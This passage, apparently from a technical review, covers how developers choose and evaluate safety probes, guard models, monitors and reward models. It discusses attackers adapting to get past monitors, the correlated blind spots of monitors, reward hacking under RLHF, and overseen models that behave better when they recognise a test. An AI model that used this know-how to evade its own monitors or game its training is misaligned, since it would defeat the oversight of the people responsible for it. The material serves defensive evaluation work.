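| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
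| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary validation, with the Llama probe last. On unseen datasets, the Llama probe came second, far ahead of both Qwen probes.

This is partly because a probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a prompt's source often revealed its label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Accuracy also fell on five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, by an average of 12.5 points when the whole dataset was new to the probe.

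None of the remedies Fomin tried closed the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight in training and balancing the kinds of attack, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. These experiments don't test importance-weighted validation, because they changed the training weights and did not make the data resemble a particular deployment.

The best threshold did not carry over to new datasets either. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who fixed it at 0.5 would have been far from the best setting on several of them.

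This test can still be too easy, because similar datasets may remain in training. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests together, instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A developer who is mainly concerned about new kinds of attack should leave out all the datasets that contain a given kind together.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five probe designs. The study comes from the same company as the earlier one and shares a researcher with it, so it is not an independent replication. The average AUC on new datasets was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design, compared with 0.998 for ordinary cross-validation of a linear probe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks from familiar datasets but only 38.9% from new ones.

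The best design depended on the measure. The table gives the results on unseen datasets. The first column is the AUC averaged over datasets, the second is the AUC on the pooled prompts from all datasets, and the third uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Probe design | Average AUC | Pooled AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | **0.845** | 80.0% |
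| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention, all tokens | **0.918** | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | **82.1%** |

The best design also depended on the dataset, and each of the five outperformed the other four on at least two datasets. The linear last-token probe had the lowest overall accuracy, but it caught every attack in one dataset of injections in tool responses, while the design with the highest overall accuracy caught 6.6% of them. Every design flagged at least 97% of the harmless conversations in one set about using software tools, so the averages would be of very little use to a developer whose product resembles that set.

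Holding out whole datasets is therefore a good way to test whether a classifier is ready for new inputs. It is less reliable for choosing the best classifier, because the result depends so much on which datasets the developer happened to collect. The results on each dataset matter more than the average, especially for the datasets closest to the planned use.

Developers can also test classifiers on small shifts they create themselves. David and colleagues added about three ordinary typing errors near the end of each prompt. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of attacks caught by the last-token probe fell by 12 percentage points, while the designs that read the whole prompt lost at most 0.5 points. When they instead put a typo in every second word, the small neural network lost 16.8 points and the attention probe lost 3.8. Such a test needs no new labels, because the errors don't change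 what the user is asking for.

### Comparing guard models

Many developers choose among published guard models, which are safety classifiers that other companies have already trained. A fair comparison requires the same false-positive rate for each. Fomin adjusted the threshold of the Llama-based probe to match the false-positive rates of two guard models from Meta:

| Classifier | False alarms | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden injections caught | Password extraction caught |
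|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

The probe did worse than PromptGuard 2 in three of the four categories but better than LlamaGuard in three. The mix of attacks matters as much as the threshold. For a product that faces only direct harmful requests and hidden injections, LlamaGuard catches more attacks if more than about half are direct requests, and the probe catches more otherwise. Developers of a public chatbot and developers of an agent that reads email could therefore reasonably choose different classifiers. The comparison may favour the guard models, because the probe was tested only on datasets it hadn't been trained on, while the guard models may have been trained on similar prompts.

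Prompted language models are harder to compare at the same false-positive rate, but changing the prompt has much the same effect as moving a threshold. When Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four prompts, the share of hidden injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts and found that none reduced both false alarms and misses compared with their original. A developer comparing two language models should therefore test several prompts for each, because one model may seem better only because its prompt makes it flag more inputs.

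Accuracy on published test prompts can also overstate how well a classifier handles new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, including 145 unpublished ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The gap was only 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

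Young suggests that some guard models had seen the published prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts probably explains another part of the gap. The new set had 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, while the published set had hundreds of harmless ones. A guard that catches 60% of attacks and never raises a false alarm would be 76% accurate on a set that is 40% harmless, but only 63% accurate on the new prompts.

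The study is still a good reason to test guard models on unpublished prompts and report results for attacks and harmless inputs separately. A small gap in accuracy between published and unpublished prompts isn't enough to choose a model, because a guard can do equally badly on both. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, a fault that an accuracy score does not show.

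### Thresholds on new kinds of traffic

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed evidence on whether a threshold set on one dataset works on others. They trained the Iris Cyber Probe on the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's language model. They set its thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation sessions, then kept them fixed on other data.

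On the full test set, which came from the same sources as the validation data, the probe flagged 0.98% of harmless sessions at the 1% setting and 5.44% at the 5% setting, close to both targets. Results varied widely between particular kinds of data. The first four rows of the table are parts of that test set, and the last two are outside collections.

| Harmless test data | Flagged at 1% setting | Flagged at 5% setting |
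|---|---|---|
| Sessions from automated attack testing | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Sessions from Gray Swan, a security company | 1.75% | 19.30% |
| Security conversations from Handshake, a data vendor | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Isolated questions about security | 2.00% | 5.73% |

The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points. Even without it, the false-positive rate at the 5% setting varied by a factor of 17. A developer should not expect a validated threshold to produce the same false-positive rate on a new product, and should measure the share the classifier flags there before letting it block anyone.

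This variation affects which threshold is best. On the full test set, moving from the 1% to the 5% setting raised the share of harmful sessions caught from 80.2% to 94.1%. Under the cost formula, the 5% setting is better at a prevalence of 0.01% only if a missed session is worse than about 3,200 false alarms. If harmless traffic consists of ordinary coding sessions and the catch rates stay the same, that number falls to about 340.

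The ranking of classifiers also changed. Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three general language models that judged the same material. The table gives the AUC for false-positive rates below 10%, scaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first column shows results for finding harmful passages within long sessions, and the second for judging single requests.

| Classifier | Passages in long sessions | Isolated requests |
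|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | **0.884** | 0.867 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.781 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.769 | **0.893** |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.756 | 0.889 |

The probe went from first place to last. One possible reason, besides the change of task, is that the same automated procedure labelled both the probe's training data and the long test sessions. The probe may have learned patterns specific to that procedure, which would not help with isolated requests from an outside benchmark. On ordinary coding sessions, the language models flagged at most 0.09% at the 5% setting, compared with 0.56% for the probe, but they judged whole sessions while the probe monitored every token.

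The probe had the highest AUC on isolated requests when the calculation included all false-positive rates. Its lead came from rates above 10%, which few products could tolerate. A developer should compare classifiers only at false-positive rates that the product can accept.

The right choice also depends on what the product does with an alert. Alfano and colleagues trained matching probes with either a label for each passage or one label for each session. Passage labels were much better for finding harmful requests, scoring 0.900 compared with 0.641 at one training setting. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947. A system that blocks single replies needs a probe trained on passage labels, while a system that sends whole sessions to a reviewer may do better with one trained on session labels.

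Some rankings did carry over. Three probe designs ranked in the same order with two sets of training data and on two kinds of test data, although their scores differed greatly. When trained only on data from automated attack testing, the Iris design scored 0.937 on similar sessions but only 0.698 on deployment and vendor data. Adding deployment and vendor data to its training raised the second score to 0.836. As with the ImageNet architectures, source data seem more reliable for choosing a design to retrain than for choosing among finished models.

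### Reweighting and label-free accuracy estimates

Importance weighting can help estimate the false-positive part of the cost formula. If a developer expects 90% of harmless sessions to resemble ordinary coding and 10% to resemble the Gray Swan sessions, the Iris probe's expected false-positive rate at the 5% setting is 0.9 × 0.56% + 0.1 × 19.3%, or about 2.4%. This works as long as the validation data contain every important kind of harmless traffic.

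Weighting test inputs to match deployment traffic doesn't work for the miss rate. When 99.9% of deployment inputs are harmless, the weights mostly reflect the harmless traffic, and some attacks may get a high weight only because their topic is popular with ordinary users. The developer should weight harmless inputs and attacks separately. For the attacks, the developer has to judge how likely each kind is and give it a range of weights, as in the earlier example of customer messages.

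Methods that estimate accuracy without labels are poorly suited to rare harms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that misses every attack loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. In Garg and colleagues' image and text tests, even the most accurate results for thresholded confidence were off by 0.8 points on average. Agreement between classifiers has the same weakness, since two classifiers that each flag less than 1% of inputs agree on more than 98% of inputs, however many attacks they miss.

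A developer could try to estimate just the miss rate from the classifier's scores, but that requires the scores to mean the same thing on new attacks. The results on unseen datasets suggest they often don't. Fomin's best thresholds varied widely, and David and colleagues' small neural network had an average AUC of 0.844 within datasets but only 0.747 when they pooled the prompts. The network could rank prompts within a dataset, but its scores were not comparable between datasets. Confidence scores are safer for deciding which inputs a person should check than for choosing a classifier.

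### Labelling the inputs that only one classifier flags

A developer can choose between two classifiers by labelling a few inputs from real traffic, without estimating the prevalence of harmful inputs or either classifier's miss rate. Suppose the developer runs both classifiers on the same million inputs. Classifier A flags 3,000 that classifier B doesn't, and B flags 1,000 that A doesn't. The developer labels a random 1,000 of A's 3,000 and finds 30 harmful, which suggests about 90 in all. The developer then labels all 1,000 of B's and finds 50 harmful.

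A therefore catches about 40 more harmful inputs than B and raises about 1,960 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is worse than about 49 false alarms. The figure of 40 has a standard error of about 13, so the break-even point could plausibly be between 30 and 140 false alarms per miss. If the developer considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, this estimate is precise enough to choose A.

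Labeling 2,000 randomly chosen inputs instead would be almost useless, because only about one would be harmful at a prevalence of 0.05%. Labels on disagreements don't show whether either classifier is good enough to release. The developer still needs a separate collection of attacks to judge that, because attacks that both classifiers miss are very hard to find in traffic.

When the developer can get such labels, this is the most reliable of these methods for choosing between two safety classifiers, because it uses real inputs and counts both kinds of mistake. But it measures performance only on the attacks in current traffic, and attackers may change their methods once the new classifier starts blocking them.

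## Choosing an oversight model whose inputs react to the choice

The methods described so far assume that the deployment distribution is the same whichever candidate the developer chooses. This is often false for an oversight model. People who want harmful help keep changing a request until it gets past the filter, so the requests that arrive depend on what the filter misses. A language model trained on a reward model's scores produces more of whatever the reward model overrates. A monitor chosen today may have to watch a model that the developer hasn't trained yet, so the monitor can't be tested on that model's outputs.

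### A target that depends on the candidate

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write P(f) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying candidate f. The developer wants the candidate with the lowest

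R_{P(f)}(f) = E_{P(f)}[loss(f(x), y)],

which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. The candidate appears twice in the formula because it makes the predictions and also influences which inputs arrive.

While model g is in use, the developer can run any candidate f on current traffic and measure R_{P(g)}(f). But deploying f can change the traffic, so the developer needs R_{P(f)}(f), which current traffic gives directly only when f is g. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that data exist only for models already deployed, so developers always have to extrapolate the reaction to a new model.

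### Two monitors and two types of attack

Suppose an AI system faces two types of attack, A and B, and 90% of past attacks were type A. The table shows the share of attacks that each of two monitors misses.

| Monitor | Type A | Type B | Past attacks (90% A) | After attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 5% | 40% | **8.5%** | 40% |
| Monitor 2 | 20% | 25% | 20.5% | **25%** |

Monitor 1 is much better on past attacks. But type B attacks get past either monitor more often than type A attacks do, so attackers who learn what works will switch to type B, and monitor 2 will then be the better choice. If a share s of attacks is type B, monitor 1 misses 5 + 35s per cent of all attacks and monitor 2 misses 20 + 5s per cent, so they miss equally many when half of attacks are type B.

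That calculation assumes that type B makes up the same share of attacks under both monitors, which may be wrong. Switching from A to B raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 40% against monitor 1, but only from 20% to 25% against monitor 2, so attackers have less reason to switch under monitor 2. If type B stays at 10% of attacks under monitor 2, monitor 1 is better only if type B would make up less than about 44% of attacks under monitor 1. If every attacker switched to B under monitor 2, that limit would be about 57%.

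*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes deployment as a game in which the developer picks a model and the environment responds with a distribution. If attackers always respond with the attack type that works best against the chosen model, a candidate's performative risk is its miss rate on its worst type, and choosing the candidate with the lowest risk is the same as applying the minimax rule. Attackers have a reason to bring about the worst case, whereas in the customer-message example planning for it was a precaution against an unlikely mix.

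Attackers can also try again, and one who makes five independent attempts of type B gets past monitor 2 at least once about 76% of the time and past monitor 1 about 92% of the time.

### What the earlier methods lose

Importance weighting requires source data that cover the target distribution. If someone invents an attack to get past a new monitor, the source data contain nothing like it, and no weighting can make up for that. Each candidate monitor also has its own target distribution, so it needs its own weights, and errors in the weights no longer affect all candidates alike.

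Robust selection allows the groups' shares to change but assumes that each group stays the same. Monitor 2's worst miss rate of 25% applies only to types A and B as they appeared in the test data. An attacker may find a variant of type B that monitor 2 misses 60% of the time, or a type C that nobody has tested.

Label-shift correction assumes that harmful inputs look the same as before. Suppose that 1% of inputs are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and flags 1% of harmless inputs, so that it flags 1.89% of all traffic. If attackers learn to avoid it and the catch rate falls to 30%, it flags 1.29%, which the correction converts to a prevalence of about 0.33%. The estimated prevalence falls by about two-thirds, although harmful inputs are just as common and the monitor misses seven times as many of them.

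Estimates based on agreement need models that make different mistakes. Attackers concentrate on inputs that get past the monitor in use, and an input that fools one monitor is more likely to fool another with similar training. The two monitors therefore agree on many inputs that both get wrong.

### A replay of recorded attacks

The Iris Cyber Probe shows how good a monitor can look before anyone adapts to it. Alfano and colleagues tested it on attacks that an automated attacker had already made on Beam, the model it monitors. The attacker had made 15,507 attempts at 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged all but 87 of these successes by the end of the reply. Counting flagged attacks as blocked lowers the success rate to 0.56%.

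The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so the 0.56% describes attacks designed against Beam without the probe. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe flagged would probably do better. The 87 remaining successes covered 16 of the 88 behaviours, down from 77 without the probe. The attacker therefore found an unflagged route to 18% of the behaviours, with an average of 176 attempts per behaviour, without trying to avoid the probe. Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques for Gemini do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

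### Why training finds a reward model's errors

A reward model scores a language model's replies during training, and the training makes high-scoring replies more common. Developers usually add a penalty, with a strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reached the best trade-off between score and penalty, the probability of each reply y would be

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

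where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and r(y) is its score. *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which of a robot's mistakes training will amplify.

A small example shows why accuracy can be a poor guide. Suppose every reply should score 0, except for a kind of bad reply that should score −1 and makes up 1% of the starting model's output. Reward model V wrongly gives the bad replies a score of 1 and scores everything else correctly. Reward model W scores the bad replies correctly but wrongly gives −1 to 5% of the good ones. On the starting model's replies, V is wrong 1% of the time and W 5%. With β = 0.2, training with V multiplies the weight of the bad replies by e⁵, or about 148, and their share rises to 60%. Training with W almost eliminates the bad replies, along with some good ones that other good replies can replace, so W is a much better choice.

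Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found that the changes in real training levelled off at about half the size the formula predicts. The changes still go in the predicted direction. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies that contain apologies.

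Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the trained model moved away from the starting model, its gold score first rose and then fell, even as the score being optimised kept rising. The penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model.

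How much training a reward model can withstand also depends on its data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across possible replies, K is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation does not raise the limit. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3σ and 100,000 allow 3.9σ, so ten times the data raises the limit by only about 20%. The same kind of curve fitted the results of experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters closely. A developer should therefore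 compare reward models at the amount of training planned, since the better one after light training may not be the better one after heavy training.

### Whether benchmarks predict the result of training

Reward-model benchmarks usually measure how often a model prefers the better of several fixed replies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how well such a score predicts performance in two uses. In the first, a language model writes 16 replies and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies. In the second, they trained a language model against each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results.

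The difference fits the notation above, since the inputs react to the choice in training but not when the reward model only picks from 16 replies, which are the same for every candidate. Malik and colleagues also found that results dropped significantly when the reward model had been built from a different fine-tuned model than the language model it was training, even if both descended from the same base model, or when the two had different training prompts. For this reason, some reward models with top benchmark scores gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

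Other studies also found that reward models' benchmark scores are weak evidence of how training will turn out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after training. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model once with each of two reward models that had comparable benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but in one the language model's performance collapsed.

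Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the standard of true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement from training stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They argue that only some errors matter. If a reward model ranks a bad reply above a good one but scores the bad reply below the language model's current average, training generally won't make the bad reply more common. Ignoring such errors usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, though still a weak one. This adjusted accuracy depends on the language model's own replies, so the same reward model can get different scores for different language models.

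### Forecasting the reaction

A developer who plans to replace a reward model can forecast the first reaction without any training. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the developer:

1. samples about 16 replies per prompt from the current language model;
2. scores each reply with the old and the new reward model;
3. calculates, within each prompt, the covariance between a feature of the replies, such as their length, and the change in score.

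If longer replies gain more from the new reward model, the covariance is positive and replies should get longer. Wang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before training. With artificially edited reward models, the forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 consistently predicted changes and accounted for 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps. For three real replacements, the forecasts accounted for 66%.

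Forecasting quality was harder. Wang and colleagues used the same method to rank six edited reward models by how much training would widen the gap between the reward model's score and stronger judges' scores. The forecast had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the results after 20 to 30 steps, but −0.77 after 160 to 200 steps. The actual ranking had reversed by then, so a short trial run would also have misled the developer. The three real replacements kept their order. All these results come from one language model with 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how soon such forecasts would fail for a larger one.

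### Labels from judges with the same blind spots

Measuring any of these risks requires correct labels, and developers often get labels from another AI model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model acting as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they become more capable, so shared errors may become a larger problem.

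The labels for the Iris probe also came from a language-model judge. Alfano and colleagues read passages that the probe had flagged but the judge had called harmless, from sessions with harm elsewhere. Many of these passages seemed harmful, and the test had counted these correct alerts as false alarms. Reading alerts can reveal such mistakes, but not harmful passages that both the probe and the judge missed.

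Some shared errors can be found without labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This gives a minimum rate of shared error, but it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one. Models trained to be consistent make mostly this second kind of error, so a low rate on this test does not show that they share few errors.

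The overseen model can also make the labels misleading. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could usually distinguish traditional tests from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, failures will be rarer in testing than in use and may also look different. A monitor chosen on the failures collected in testing may then miss failures that occur in use.

### Attacking each candidate separately

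The most direct way to estimate R_{P(f)}(f) is to run new attacks against every candidate, with the same attackers, budget and feedback. Reusing attacks that got past the current monitor biases the comparison against it, because it misses all of them by construction and almost any other candidate will look better.

The result depends heavily on the attacker. Alfano and colleagues gave two automated attackers the same 100 harmful objectives and up to 256 attempts at each, against the same model with the same defences. One achieved 84% of the objectives and the other 54%. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on a candidate's vulnerability, and a stronger attacker might change how the candidates rank. In the two-monitor example, testers who know only type A will choose monitor 1.

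### Testing on a model generation held out

Nobody can attack or sample a model that does not exist yet, but the developer can treat past generations of the overseen model as domains. The developer chooses a monitor using every generation except the newest, then measures its regret on the newest. This tests whether the selection procedure would have worked for the newest generation, but it is weak evidence about the next one, because most developers have only a few generations to use and the next may differ more from its predecessors than they did from each other.

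In an encouraging related result from Alfano and colleagues, a probe trained on sessions from a DeepSeek model scored 0.897 on Beam's sessions, compared with 0.926 for a probe trained on Beam's own. But both probes read Beam's activations, so the test changed the text and not the model being monitored. Such a probe works only with the model whose activations it was built for, so the developer is choosing a design to retrain for the next model, as Malik and colleagues recommend for reward models.

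### Using monitors that differ

The developer can also run both monitors and flag whatever either one flags, which raises the number of false alarms but lowers the miss rate. If the monitors' errors were independent, both would miss 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of type B attacks. In general, two monitors with miss rates p₁ and p₂ both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues apply this formula to pairs of models that judge factual claims. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With these values, the two monitors would both miss 17.6% or 15.5% of type B attacks. Choosing monitors from different families would help a little, but the result would still be far from 10%.

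The measured benefit was even smaller. With that probe, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims accepted by both models from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another probe it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the developer should measure the shared errors of the pair it plans to use. Even a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

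Adding judges soon stops helping much if their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to fewer than five. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

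### Choosing again on a schedule

Attackers and overseen models keep changing, so the developer has to repeat the selection. But switching to whichever monitor does best on the latest traffic can lead to an endless cycle. Suppose monitor 2 misses 30% of type A attacks instead of 20%. While monitor 1 is running, attackers use type B, of which monitor 1 misses 40% and monitor 2 misses 25%, so the developer switches to monitor 2. Attackers then move to type A, of which monitor 2 misses 30% and monitor 1 misses 5%, so the developer switches back. Once attackers have adapted to each switch, the miss rate alternates between 40% and 30%, whereas keeping monitor 2 would hold it at 30%. Switching helps only if the developer can do it faster than attackers adapt.

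Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Choosing among a few finished monitors doesn't allow such small changes to the model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a trade-off for models that learn continuously. Deploying updates too eagerly can cause shifts in the data that keep the process from settling, but if updates are never deployed, it can't reach a stable point.

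Fresh data can also make a good oversight model look bad. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a verifier that checks one requirement of a task, such as the format of an answer to a maths problem. A successful answer must also be correct. If the developer tests the verifier by how well its scores separate successes from failures, its AUC is

(1 − q) × AUC on format failures + q × AUC on other failures,

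where q is the share of failures that have the right format. As the language model learns the format, q approaches 1, and the test mostly measures whether a format checker can recognise wrong answers. In one experiment, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 and the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the verifier still detected format failures almost perfectly.

Retraining the verifier on the new outputs can make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with verifiers that checked whether programs for analysing heart signals stayed within hardware limits. When they retrained the verifiers on fresh outputs labelled by overall success, the AUC for detecting violations fell from 1.00 to about 0.9 for small neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for decision trees. Using the correct labels and adding outputs from the earlier language model, including its violations, kept the AUC at 1.00. These verifiers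 were small, and nobody has repeated the test with a large language model as the verifier. But keeping old attacks and failures in the selection data takes little effort, and it prevents the developer from choosing a monitor that can no longer catch them.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model and the language model in turn reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, and that the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

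### Failures that do not react

Many of the failures a monitor has to catch are accidents. A coding agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong file will probably do so equally often whichever monitor is running. P(f) is then the same for every candidate, and as Perdomo and colleagues show, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning. The standard methods still apply to such failures, under their usual conditions.

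The developer can therefore estimate the two parts separately. In the original two-monitor example, suppose that a share *a* of harmful inputs comes from people who adapt fully, while the rest keep the past mix of 90% type A and 10% type B. Monitor 1 misses (8.5 + 31.5*a*)% of harmful inputs and monitor 2 misses (20.5 + 4.5*a*)%, so monitor 1 is the better choice when *a* is below about 44%. The share may be well below that for a coding agent used by a company's own staff, and above it for a public chatbot. If a missed deliberate attack does more damage than a missed accident, the developer should give attacks more weight, which lowers the threshold.

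Accidental failures can start to depend on the choice of monitor if the developer trains the overseen model to avoid the monitor's flags. This training removes the failures that the monitor catches and leaves the ones it misses, even though nobody is trying to evade it. Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training lets the developer keep using past failures to compare monitors.
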